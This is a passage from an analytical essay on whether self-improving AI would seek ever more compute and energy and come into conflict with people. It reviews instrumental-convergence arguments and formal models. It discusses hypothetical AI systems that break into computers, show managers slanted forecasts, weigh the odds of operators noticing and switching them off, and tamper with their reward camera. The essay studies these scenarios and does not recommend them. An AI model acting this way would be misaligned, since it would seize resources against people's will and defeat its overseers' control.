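# Resource growth and AI expansion: whether self-improving systems would need ever more computing power and energy

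## The claim that AI growth leads to conflict over resources

Artificial intelligence needs chips, power stations, buildings and cooling machinery. Some AI researchers and philosophers argue that a self-improving AI would tend to acquire ever more of this equipment, and that this growth would eventually bring it into conflict with people. The argument took its present form between 2007 and 2012, in writing on the risks of AI more capable than humans, and has since appeared in television interviews and popular books.

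The claim is roughly that a machine that makes itself smarter will seek more computers, which take more electricity, water and land. These resources are limited and people need them too, so, the argument goes, a machine much smarter than people would win any conflict over them.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies much of today's AI, described such a conflict on Canadian television, in BNN Bloomberg's *'50-50 chance' that AI outsmarts humanity, Geoffrey Hinton says* (2024). He imagined two chatbots, one slightly more self-interested than the other. The more self-interested one "will grab more data centers" because it knows that having more of them can make it smarter. The two then compete, the more competitive one wins, and people are "left in the dust".

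Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that the solar system's abundant resources would not by themselves keep a powerful AI from harming humans. On the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, under the heading *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, they say the AI would start out on Earth, where it could use the oceans as coolant. If it later surrounded the Sun with machinery to collect the light, little would reach the plants on Earth. Sparing people might take almost none of the AI's resources, but they think it would still need a reason to do so.

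### Four premises and a conclusion

Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. An AI that improves itself, or that evolves, has a drive to expand.
2. Expansion takes more and more computing power and energy, and this demand does not level off.
3. The AI's demand falls on resources that people also need.
4. The result is conflict. The AI and the people do not share the resources or trade for them, and the AI does not settle somewhere else, such as in space.

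From these follows the conclusion that the growth of such an AI leads to conflict with people over resources.

Premise 1 describes a tendency to expand but doesn't specify how far. An AI with that tendency could still stop at one building, so the argument also needs premise 2. Premise 3 concerns resources that people also need, because an AI that consumed only rock on the far side of the Moon could grow for a long time without competing with anyone. Premise 4 is about behaviour, which a shared need does not determine. For example, two countries that draw on the same river sometimes fight over it and sometimes sign a treaty. "Conflict" here covers any case in which an AI takes or keeps resources against people's will, whether by force, theft or deception, and need not mean war.

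The argument works only if all four premises are true. As an illustration, if each premise had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four were true would be about 41% (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). Even if a premise is false, AI and people could still come into conflict for other reasons. For example, an AI with no interest in growing might fight to avoid being switched off.

### Compute, efficiency and self-improvement

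Compute, short for computing power, is the amount of calculation that chips can do or have done. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) distinguish training compute, which produces a model, from experimental compute, which researchers use to test ideas, and inference compute, which runs the finished model.

Computing power requires chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once. The chips need electricity, nearly all of which ends up as heat, so they also need cooling, often with water. The whole installation needs land, roads and power lines. The supply of electricity limits how many chips a site can run, so companies tend to state the size of a data centre in watts. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Wouldn't AI only care about the digital realm?* that even an AI with no interest in the physical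 world would have uses for matter and energy, because its calculations have to happen somewhere.

Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability, so halving the compute doubles the efficiency. Efficiency rises when researchers find better methods. Their simple yardstick is the time needed to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Better algorithms cut that time by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 each year. A developer can use such a gain to train the same model with far less compute, or use the same compute to train a better one. The definition doesn't specify which will happen, and much of the dispute over premise 2 depends on that.

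Self-improvement means that an AI system does the research or engineering that makes it, or its successors, more capable. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro describes a single system that understands its own behaviour and changes itself. Cunningham and colleagues study a looser process, in which AI models help with the research that produces the next models. In both cases, the improvement can come from better algorithms or more hardware. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction, remarks in *The Problem* (2024) that giving an AI ten times the computing power is sometimes just a matter of connecting ten times as many GPUs. But an AI that only rewrites its algorithms gets better without taking up more space. Self-improvement therefore doesn't necessarily involve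 expansion, and a claim that one leads to the other needs a supporting argument.

### Goals, drives and the origins of the argument

That argument usually starts by distinguishing final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help with something else. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) imagines an AI whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. Such an AI would not value electricity for its own sake, but getting electricity would be an instrumental goal because the computers that calculate the decimals run on it. An AI whose final goal is to count the grains of sand on a beach might well have the same instrumental goal. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental goals, such as gaining resources.

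The idea of self-improvement is older than this concern with resources. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces it to Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that machines able to learn would probably soon surpass people and at some stage take control. Later writers most often quote a 1965 statement by the mathematician I. J. Good. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people in all intellectual activities could design better machines than people can, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Yampolskiy (2015) quotes Good alongside the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who said that programs with a real capacity for self-improvement would start "a rapid evolutionary process". Good's passage does not discuss the resources that the better machines would need.

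Omohundro's paper *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007) lists resource acquisition among four "drives" of self-improving systems and connects it with "rapid physical expansion and imperialism". Another of the four is efficiency, so the theory described an agent that seeks more resources while trying to use less of them for each task. Omohundro's *The basic AI drives* (2008) defines a drive as a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it. Bostrom generalized the idea in 2012 as the instrumental convergence thesis, and concluded that a very wide range of final goals would give a superintelligence without rivals a reason to acquire resources without limit.

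Bostrom also objected to the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological pull that people feel and sometimes resist, whereas the theory needs only a reason to act. Most people have good reasons to file a tax return, Bostrom observes, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. The objection matters for premise 1, where "drive" or "urge" can mean quite different things.

### Three meanings of an "urge to expand"

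People who say that AI has an urge to expand may mean that an AI agent chooses expansion as a means to its goals. They may mean that selection favours expansion, so that variants that copy or spread themselves faster become more common, whether or not any of them wants to spread. Or they may only mean that AI is growing because people pay for it to grow.

Meta, the owner of Facebook, announced the project in December 2024 as a $10 billion data centre with 4 million square feet of buildings on former farmland in Richland Parish, according to Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Selects Northeast Louisiana*. By July 2026 the plan had grown from 2 gigawatts (Quartz, 2026) to 5 gigawatts (a gigawatt is a billion watts), and the cost had risen to more than $50 billion. The new floor area is nearly 10 million square feet, according to the state agency's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for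 North Louisiana Project*. The site houses Hyperion, Meta's largest cluster of chips for training AI. It should draw about four times as much power as New Orleans does at its peak, according to IEEFA's *Entergy's data center-driven natural gas buildout will cost Louisiana residents* (2026).

People pay for all of this growth. Meta's managers decided on it, and the utility company Entergy is building gas-fired power plants for it. *Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar as utility seeks approval for seven more* (Hawkins, 2026) reported that Entergy was preparing in November 2026 to ask regulators to approve seven more plants. Meta has promised to cover the cost of ten power plants and to help finance some 240 miles of transmission lines, while the state grants generous tax relief, according to *Meta再砸400亿美元，加码路易斯安那州数据中心* (李), a report on a Chinese financial news site. Fortune (2026) described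 other companies as similarly racing to secure land, power and financing, often with borrowed money. None of this requires an AI that wants anything. If investors lost faith or the regulators refused, the growth would slow or stop.

Suppose instead that a model at Hyperion is working on a hard problem, calculates that it would succeed sooner with twice as many chips, and tries to get them. It might ask for them, show the managers a slanted revenue forecast, or break into computers elsewhere. Here the expansion is an instrumental goal. It can appear in the first model of its kind, with no rivals or ancestors, and it depends on what the model believes. If the model learned that more chips would not help, it would have no reason to seek them. But a refusal from regulators might not stop the model, because it would still have a reason to look for chips elsewhere.

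Selection would work in another way. Hundreds of variants of a model might share the site, with managers giving more chips to the variants that attract more use and engineers deriving the next generation from those. After enough rounds, most of the chips at Hyperion would run variants that are good at attracting use, perhaps because they keep their users talking for longer. None of the variants would need to have a plan or know what a data centre is. The process needs copying, some variation between the copies, and time, and people could redirect it by changing which variants they copy.

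These kinds of growth can occur together. In Hinton's example of two chatbots, the self-interested one grabs data centres to make itself smarter, which is a choice of means, and then "evolution" takes over, which is selection. Somebody must also have paid for the data centres. But evidence for one kind of growth is not automatically evidence for another. Meta's move from 2 gigawatts to 5 is good evidence of what Meta is willing to spend, but almost no evidence of whether a model would try to expand if it had the chance.

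### Demand for AI and demand by AI

The word "demand" also needs care. Demand for AI is what people and firms want from AI, such as answers, code and images, and the chips and electricity needed to produce them. Demand by AI is what an AI would want, or take, for its own ends. Forecasts of electricity use in data centres are about demand for AI, while the argument for conflict, as Omohundro and Bostrom made it, is about demand by AI.

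In *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* (Darden School of Business), the economist Anton Korinek describes both humans and machines as entities that absorb scarce resources, such as food for humans and electricity for machines. He counts technology firms such as Google and Facebook as early examples of such machines, and the $20 billion that these and similar firms spent on server farms in 2018 as resources that went to the machines' advancement. This may be a sensible simplification for a study of prices and incomes, but it doesn't suit the question of conflict between AI and people, because people at those firms decided to build the server farms and could have decided otherwise.

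Cases on the border between demand for AI and demand by AI will become more common as AI systems act on people's behalf. The two kinds of demand differ in who decides how much is enough. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) considers a coming decade in which agents carry out long and complex tasks across the economy with little direct oversight. Suppose one of these agents rents extra servers to finish a job. If the client would gladly pay the bill, the servers are part of the demand for AI. If the agent rents servers that cost far more than the job is worth to the client, the excess is demand by AI, even though a person set the goal. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), a robot whose designers ask only that it win at chess breaks into computers to get more processing power.

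Selection among AI variants can operate through demand by people or demand by AI. As long as people choose which variants get chips, the demand is theirs. If variants began copying themselves onto machines without permission, the demand would come from the AI, even if no variant had a goal in any meaningful sense.

AI's demand for resources could also harm people without the kind of conflict described in premise 4. Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz have considered a future in which superintelligent machines earn so much more than people that they command a growing share of all scarce resources, until most people fall below subsistence. Such machines could outbid people without using force or theft.

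### What "robust" means

It is easy to imagine a scenario in which an AI and people fight over electricity. It is harder to tell whether growing demand for compute is a reason to expect conflict across different AI goals, technologies and balances of power.

How many resources an AI can use depends partly on its goal. An AI that calculates digits of pi can always use more computing power, while one that keeps a building at a steady temperature may run out of uses for more chips quite early. Technology affects how much compute a task takes, where the energy comes from, and how hard it is to obtain resources that nobody else is using. The balance of power could range from one AI that no one can stop, through many AIs that check one another, to systems that people can still switch off. Bostrom attaches similar conditions to his own conclusion about unlimited acquisition, since an agent that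 lacks easy ways to gather resources, or that has rivals of similar strength, may not benefit from expanding.

The claim that AI growth leads to conflict could be probable without being robust. If the world were heading for a single dominant AI with an insatiable goal, conflict might be very likely, but the claim would still depend on those particular facts. People who wanted to prevent the conflict would then know which facts to change.

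## Why resources help with almost any goal

The best-known argument for premise 1 is instrumental convergence. An AI that is good at finding means to its goal would have a reason to seek resources, whether or not it values growth, because more resources usually allow a better result.

### Omohundro's two drives

Omohundro argues that the chess robot that breaks into computers for processing power could also use money, to buy chess books and hire tutors. Robbing a bank would serve its goal of winning games, and nothing in that goal counts against robbery. Getting resources early would let the robot use them for longer and keep them from others. Since most resources lie in space, Omohundro expects such systems to explore space and try to get there first. If others already hold the resources, the systems could obtain them by methods ranging from trade to theft and murder.

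The same robot would try to get more out of the resources it already has. Finding a better search algorithm uses resources once, but the algorithm then saves computing power on every later move. Omohundro therefore expects autonomous systems to work quickly on using every joule of energy and bit of storage well. Such a system would also follow what Omohundro calls the resource balance principle, shifting resources between its parts until one more unit would add equally to the goal in any part.

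How efficiency affects a system's total demand for resources depends on its goal. Suppose a better algorithm halves the computing power needed to win a game. A robot that has to win 1,000 games then needs only half as many chips. But a robot whose goal is to win as many games as possible has no reason to give up any chips, and it has more reason to get additional ones, because each now brings twice as many wins as before.

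The balance principle should also govern the choice between the two drives. An agent would spend a day improving its algorithms if that brought more wins than a day spent looking for chips. If its algorithms were crude and chips were expensive, it might work on efficiency for a long time before it tried to acquire anything. An agent can therefore have a resource drive in Omohundro's sense and still go for long periods without expanding.

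### Bostrom's version

Bostrom lists five things that would help with a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations: resources, survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking and better technology. He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

People gather far more than they need to live, often for the sake of status or friends. Bostrom argues that even an AI without a social life would have reason to gather more than the computers that run its mind. With mature technology, an agent could turn matter and energy into almost anything, including faster computers, backup systems and defences. Getting more resources would also take much less effort. Once an agent can build a space probe that copies itself, it needs to launch only one successful probe, and the copies can carry out the rest of the expansion. Even an agent that cares only about its home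 planet could use distant resources to calculate better ways of arranging that planet, or to protect it.

Bostrom also considers an agent that values benefits less the further off they are. Such an agent could still have reason to keep expanding. The resources it would gain by launching a probe in a hundred million years are worth almost nothing to it now, but so are the resources it would spend on the launch. Discounting shrinks both by the same factor, so they compare roughly as they would without it.

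The claim about unlimited acquisition applies to what Bostrom calls a singleton, an agent with no significant rivals. An agent that arrives late may find that others already hold everything within reach. An agent that doesn't know whether other superintelligences exist faces strategic considerations that Bostrom says we do not fully understand. Even a singleton might leave a useful technology undeveloped because developing it would take too many resources, or because the agent has committed itself not to. Bostrom's strongest conclusion therefore describes a world with one dominant agent that can expand using very few resources, which is very different from a world where AI systems run on other people's servers.

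### A universe divided into regions

These arguments were informal. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents a mathematical model of when an agent would leave part of the universe alone.

The model divides the universe into regions. Each region is in some state, and at each step the agent chooses an action for every region. The agent has a pool of resources that it divides among the regions, and what it can do in a region depends on the resources it sends there. Some actions use up resources and others produce new ones. The term is broad enough to include technology, or whatever the agent needs to reach a distant region. When the agent stops, each region's final state has a certain utility for it, and the total is the sum:

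U = U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ

Of all the plans it could carry out, the agent picks one with the highest total.

An agent is indifferent to a region if it assigns the same utility to every state of that region. For instance, it might not care what happens where people live. It would then act there only to achieve something elsewhere.

A "cheap lunch" is a plan for one region that may need some resources to start but doesn't permanently use them up, and that produces something new along the way. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give the example of solar panels, which take energy to make but later generate enough to replace it. A "free lunch" is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to start. A cheap lunch is compatible with the agent's plans for other regions if it uses only resources those plans leave idle.

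By Theorem 1, if an agent is indifferent to a region and has a "cheap lunch" there that is compatible with one of its best plans, then at least one of its best plans includes an action that produces new resources in that region. The proof adds the cheap lunch to a best plan. Nothing gets worse elsewhere, and the agent doesn't care about the region itself, so the plan's total value stays the same. The result is weak because a plan that leaves the region alone may be just as good.

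Theorem 2 covers the case where the agent can use the resources in other regions. Let u be the best total score the agent can reach in those regions without extra resources. If the cheap lunch provides enough resources for a plan that scores more than u there, then every best plan includes a resource-producing action in the region the agent is indifferent to.

Theorem 3 extends this to an agent that cares a little about the region. Let Δ be the most that the region's state can change the agent's utility. If the extra resources allow a total utility above u + Δ elsewhere, every best plan still includes such an action, because the gain elsewhere outweighs the agent's concern for the region.

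Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that the mathematics is easy, and their result depends mostly on its assumptions. They assume that the agent knows what every action will do and finds the best plan without effort. They also assume that it values each region separately and loses nothing by keeping idle resources. Nobody reacts to its growth unless the rules of a region already include the reaction.

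The theorems are also weaker than the paper's conclusion that rational agents will tend to "seize all available resources". Installing one solar panel on a roof counts as a resource-producing action, and so does trading fairly with the people who live there. Stripping the whole region is the best plan only if the agent keeps gaining from every additional resource it takes and has no better way to get it.

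### The Bit Universe

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the model with a toy world, the Bit Universe, in which those conditions hold. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend one unit of energy to change a 0 to a 1, or a 1 to a 0. Its utility is the number of 1s at the end, with each 1 multiplied by a weight for its region.

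For example, suppose the agent's own region holds four 0s with a weight of 1, and a neighbouring human region holds four 1s with a weight of w. Using only its own region, the agent can burn one 0 and use the energy to turn another into a 1. It can do this twice, leaving two 1s and two Xs. If it burns all four human bits instead, it has enough energy to turn all four of its own bits into 1s.

| Human bits burned | 1s in the agent's region | Total utility | If w = 0 | If w = 0.4 | If w = 0.6 |
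|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 + 4w | 2 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 + 3w | 2 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 + 2w | 3 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 + w | 3 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Burning one human bit gains the agent nothing. The energy turns one of its 0s into a 1, but the three remaining 0s yield only one more 1, so the total is still two. Burning a second human bit raises the total to three. Each pair of human bits therefore adds one 1, or half a unit per bit, so the agent burns them all if w is below ½ and spares them all if w is above ½. Theorem 3 gives the same threshold. With u = 2 and Δ = 4w, the agent must interfere if 4 > 2 + 4w, which means w < ½.

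The value of the human bits depends on how much work the agent has left to do. If its own region were already full of 1s, it would have no use for the extra energy. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's proof that an indifferent agent burns all or all but one of the bits in a region requires at least that many 0s elsewhere. The agent strips the region because it can use everything there, and an agent whose goal stops needing more resources might not do so.

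An agent with a weight above one half spares the human bits in this example, but only because people there happen to have the 1s it likes. Suppose that people prefer the pattern 1, 0, 1, 0 and their region starts out that way. With a weight of 0.6, the agent burns the two 0s for energy and leaves 1, X, 1, X. With a weight of 2, it burns some of its own bits to turn the human 0s into 1s, and leaves 1, 1, 1, 1. People lose their pattern in both cases, and the more the agent cares about the region, the stronger its reason to rearrange it.

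Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect the same of a powerful agent in the real world, because human preferences are complicated and the agent's values would have no connection with them. The assumption about the agent's values matters because an agent that gave enough weight to whatever pattern people prefer would leave 1, 0, 1, 0 as it was.

The bits in the model also can't bargain or fight back. When the agent deals with people who can, the model predicts that it will trade with them only as long as trade brings in more resources than force would. Plentiful resources elsewhere give those people little protection, because the agent can take from several regions at once.

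### Having resources and going after them

The reasoning behind all these versions has a sound core. If an agent gains new options and keeps all its old ones at no cost, the best result within its reach can't get worse, because it can always ignore the new options. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, state this as an inequality. If Π₁ is the set of policies open to an agent before the gain and Π₂ is a larger set that includes them all, then

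best value in Π₂ ≥ best value in Π₁

The two sides can be equal, in which case the new options add nothing. The result also doesn't show that an agent will use its new options well. And it applies only if the old options keep their value, which they may not, because acquiring resources takes time, changes the agent's surroundings and can provoke a response.

Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of finishing its task on the servers it already has, and would have a 90% chance with more. If trying to get more carries a 15% risk that its operators notice and switch it off, its chance of success falls to 0.85 × 0.9, or 76.5%, so an agent that cares only about the task should not try. If the risk were 5%, the chance would be 85.5%, and it should try. More servers would be useful to the agent in both cases, but trying to get them is worthwhile only if the risk is below about 11%.

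*Instrumental Divergence*, by the philosopher Gallow, centers on the difference between resources being valuable to an agent and it being rational for the agent to pursue them. Bostrom's thesis infers the second from the first. Gallow could do a lot with a billion dollars but isn't likely to try to become a billionaire, because it would take a long time and might not work. An AI whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would fail if it hoarded resources, because that would delay the milk. People who say that an AI "will be incentivised" to acquire resources often give evidence that the resources would be valuable to it, then draw conclusions about whether it would pursue them.

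A common reply is that acquiring resources would have only minor downsides for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes the downsides are minor is assuming something about the agent's desires. That assumption is unjustified if a superintelligence could want anything at all. This answer seems right for some downsides, since an agent might dislike interrupting its calculations. It is less convincing for delay and the risk of failure, which a more capable agent could often reduce whatever it wanted.

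### What random goals would favour

Gallow then asks what we could predict about an agent if we knew nothing about its desires. In Gallow's model, each way the world could turn out gets a random score for how much the agent desires it. The scores are independent, have the same average, and are as likely to fall above it as below it. The agent is therefore equally likely to prefer either of any two options, such as taking the servers or leaving them.

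When the agent has more options or makes several choices in a row, biases appear, including a somewhat greater chance of choosing options whose results are more certain. An option with one certain outcome has that outcome's score, which may be very high or very low. An option with two equally likely outcomes has the average of their scores, which has only about 71% as much spread. Since the agent picks the option with the highest score, it chooses options with a wide spread more often.

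Gallow also finds a bias towards options that lead to more choices later. For example, an agent might have to choose between taking today's prize, which ends the game, and waiting for tomorrow's. If there are five prizes and each is equally likely to be its favourite, the agent will wait on the first day with a probability of four in five. This is close to the argument for resources, since resources often keep choices open.

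But an option that leads to more choices isn't necessarily a way to gain power, or even to survive. In another of Gallow's examples, a safe option ends the game, while a round of Russian roulette leads to the same offer again if the agent survives. An agent with random desires is more likely to choose the roulette. A long plan to gain power may also leave a lot to chance, which makes such an agent less likely to choose it. Replying to comments on a draft, Gallow admitted having no idea whether the bias towards more choices or the bias against chance would be stronger in a case a commenter had raised. Gallow also finds that in many decisions an agent is more likely than not to keep its desires as they are, as Bostrom predicted, but finds no general bias towards acquiring resources.

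Gallow's result and the theorems of Benson-Tilsen and Soares can both be correct because they concern different agents. An agent with random desires would almost certainly not be indifferent to the region where people live. It would care about every detail there as much as about anything else, and also about how it reached its goals. An AI that wants only to calculate pi has no such concerns. People who think AI goals will be simple have reason to prefer the model of Benson-Tilsen and Soares, but their reason is a belief about how developers make AI systems, which neither result establishes.

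In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the thesis. Tarsney measures power by the range of outcomes, and of probabilities for those outcomes, that an agent can bring about. An agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose a position that offers everything another does and more. If the better position extends the agent's reach in every direction, almost any agent that prefers some outcomes to others will choose it, and will accept at least a small loss or risk to get there. Money, energy and compute might extend an agent's reach in this way. Tarsney adds that it takes "quite a bit of idealization" to suppose they help with every possible end, and that real choices nearly always close off some possibilities while opening others.

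When neither position includes the other, it may be impossible to tell which is more powerful without knowing the goal. Tarsney proves this with an example, given here for four outcomes. In position A, the agent can rule out one outcome, leaving a one-third chance of each of the others. In position B, it can raise the chance of one outcome to a half, leaving a one-sixth chance of each of the others.

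An agent that finds three of the outcomes perfect and one terrible prefers A, where it is certain to get a perfect one, to B, where its chance is five in six. If the agent finds only one outcome any good, it prefers B, because its chance of getting that outcome is one in two there and one in three in A. A choice between more chips and more freedom from supervision could also depend on the agent's goal in this way.

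Tarsney argues that the usefulness of power better predicts an agent's behaviour when the agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most agents would find that tempting unless their prospects were already very good or it required a very large sacrifice. The usefulness of power may predict relatively little in a world of many powerful agents, where seeking power is risky and rules out other good things.

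Tarsney also says that a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough reason to worry. That chance is a good reason to take precautions but a weaker reason to expect conflict, especially since Tarsney doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random.

### From optimal agents to trained ones

Even if an agent is likely to pursue resources, it may not pursue very many. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates the claim that agents would pursue resources from the claim that they would pursue them far enough to permanently disempower humanity. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad, who also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law, wouldn't rob a bank even if certain to get away with it. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) raises the related objection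 that convergence scenarios tend to involve an agent with one overriding goal, whereas evolved agents such as humans have no single measure of success.

Having several goals gives some protection, but Theorem 3 shows its limits. In the Bit Universe, the agent with a weight of 0.4 cares about the human region but still burns it. The outcome depends on how much an agent cares compared with what it could gain. Thorstad accepts that an AI could give far too little weight to human disempowerment, but argues that the usual evidence of faulty goals, much of it from very simple systems, doesn't show errors that large.

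Thorstad's main target is a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which compares the ways of assigning rewards to the states an agent can reach. In a very simple case, an agent can end up shut down or in either of two other states. There are six ways to assign rewards of 3, 2 and 1 to these states. Shutdown gets the highest reward in only two of them, so the other four favour staying switched on. Turner and colleagues conjectured from such results that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

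Thorstad replies with a thought experiment called Dreamland. It replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. By the same method of counting, most ways of assigning rewards now favour Dreamland. Either engineers have an easy way to make AI safe, or the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will do. Thorstad is inclined to think that a sophisticated agent would not be fooled by the added states. If so, the original count is also weak evidence about shutdown.

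Training is another problem for such counts. There are many more ways to harm an old lady who wants to cross the street than to help her, so most rearrangements of a decent person's values would favour harming her. That doesn't mean the person nearly ended up with such values, because upbringing made some values much more likely than others. Training could do the same for an AI.

To show that language models understand more than a literal instruction, Thorstad told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Thorstad then asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours to speed up the research, and the model refused, giving moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because a model's answer to a hypothetical question may differ from what it does in the middle of a long task, when it has the means to act.

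Defenders of the thesis can argue for it without assuming random goals. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) starts from AI systems whose objectives are already problematic and argues that such systems would plausibly have reasons to seek power over humans. This argument avoids the dispute over how to count goals, but it needs evidence that training will produce problematic objectives.

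Most of these theorems are about optimal agents, which always choose the best plan for a known goal. Developers, however, build an AI model by adjusting its internal numbers until its behaviour scores well in training. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that the training score, the user's instruction and the objective that best describes the model's behaviour can all differ. A theorem about optimal agents applies to a trained model only to the extent that the model pursues the assumed goal and can find the best plan.

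Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that their agent is more or less omniscient, and that their model can't be used to predict when a more limited agent would start to strip regions of their resources. But they argue that a sufficiently powerful system that roughly maximizes utility would very likely do so if it could work out how. They compare this to playing against a much stronger chess program, where you can predict that it will win without being able to predict its next move.

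The comparison with a chess program works for ability, but it may not work for goals. As AI systems get better at planning, they should miss fewer opportunities to gain resources, though they should also get better at noticing when an attempt isn't worthwhile. We can predict that the chess program will win only because we know that winning is its goal. We may not know a trained model's goal, and we couldn't tell from its greater ability whether more resources would help it achieve that goal.

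## Goals that stop needing more and goals that never do

An agent that would gain a lot from a second data centre might have no use for a third. Its demand will keep growing, as premise 2 requires, only if more resources would always help it further its goal.

The marginal value of a resource is how much one more unit helps an agent achieve its goal. For a satiable goal, such as sorting a list of a million addresses, this value falls to little or nothing beyond some amount of the resource, but for an unlimited goal, such as finding as many prime numbers as possible, it never does.

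### When an agent would stop

Getting another unit also costs something, such as work, time, or the risk that somebody objects. Let V(R) be the value to the agent of having R units, V′(R) the marginal value, and c the cost of one more unit, measured on the same scale. The agent gains by continuing as long as the marginal value is above the cost, so it acquires resources until

V′(R) = c

This rule assumes that the marginal value of resources never rises as the agent gets more of them. If a task can't be done at all with fewer than 1,000 chips, the agent has to compare whole plans instead.

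Suppose three agents must each give up 2 points of utility to get a chip. The first has a linear utility function, so every chip adds 5 points. The second has a logarithmic one, V(R) = 1,000 ln R, where R is the number of chips. Its marginal value is 1,000/R, so each chip adds less than the one before. The third gains 5 points per chip up to 100 chips and nothing after that.

| Cost per chip | Linear | Logarithmic | Capped |
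|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 0 chips | 167 chips | 0 chips |
| 2 points | no limit | 500 chips | 100 chips |
| 0.02 points | no limit | 50,000 chips | 100 chips |

The linear agent either takes nothing or never stops. The capped agent takes at most 100 chips, however cheap they become. The logarithmic agent is harder to classify, because it always values having more chips but stops at some number for any given price. When chips become a hundred times cheaper, it takes a hundred times as many. A very capable AI might obtain resources at a tiny fraction of today's cost, and a logarithmic goal could then lead to enormous expansion.

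Resources can also become harder to get as an agent grows, since it will usually take the nearest and easiest ones first. Even the linear agent would stop once getting another chip meant giving up 5 points, so an unlimited goal doesn't guarantee unlimited expansion.

### Paperclips without limit, and exactly one million

Bostrom's best-known example of an unlimited goal is the paperclip maximiser, an AI whose only aim is to make as many paperclips as possible. It values any material it uses by the number of paperclips that material could have made. If the steel in a mining robot would make 10,000 paperclips, the AI should build the robot only if it will bring in enough steel for more than 10,000. No number of paperclips is enough, so the AI stops gathering matter only when fetching more would use up more than it brings in.

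Limiting the goal to exactly one million paperclips might not make the AI stop there. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argues that a sensible agent would never be completely certain it had succeeded, because it might have miscounted or its sensors might be faulty. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, the expected value of a plan is its probability of success, and the AI can keep raising that probability after it has made the last paperclip.

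Suppose the AI has a 1% chance of being wrong after its first count, and each recount divides the remaining chance of error by ten. The first recount adds 0.9 percentage points to its chance of success, the second 0.09 and the third 0.009. If each recount also carries a 0.01% risk of losing a paperclip unnoticed, the AI should stop after two recounts. Without that risk, it always gains by counting again.

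People stop checking long before that because they have other things to do. An AI with a single goal has no other use for its time and materials, so it gives up nothing it values by building another sensor, or another computer to work out whether the sensors are accurate. A cap on the number of paperclips limits what the AI can gain from making them, but not the resources it will use to be sure it has made them. If the goal is for the million paperclips to go on existing, the AI also has reason to protect them from rust, thieves and people who might want to reclaim the steel.

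In *Instrumental Convergence*, another page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this wish for certainty would lead a superintelligence to prefer more reliable plans, whatever its goals. It would therefore tend to choose fast plans, which leave less time for things to go wrong, and plans in which other agents make few decisions.

Still, the cap makes a large difference to the risks an AI would accept. A plan to seize the world's factories might have a 10% chance of working and otherwise leave the AI with nothing. A maximiser with a million paperclips would accept the plan if success meant 10²⁰ paperclips, because the average result is 10¹⁹. An AI that wants exactly one million, and is already 99.99% sure of having them, would reduce its chance of success to 10% or less. It can gain at most 0.01 percentage points, so it should reject any plan with more than a 0.01% risk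 of failure.

This protection weakens as the AI becomes more powerful. If it could take the factories with practically no risk, even a very small gain in certainty would be worth having. The protection also weakens if the AI thinks it is likely to lose its paperclips if it does nothing.

### An agent that protects its reward

Reinforcement learning trains software to choose actions that bring it a high numerical reward. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a sufficiently advanced agent trained this way might try to take control of the reward.

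"Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward" describes a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the state of the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to an agent as its reward. The agent's past rewards have always matched both the number on the box and the number the camera saw. To find out which one determines its reward, the agent can hold a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If the reward goes up to 1, the agent has learned that it can get the highest reward whatever the world is like.

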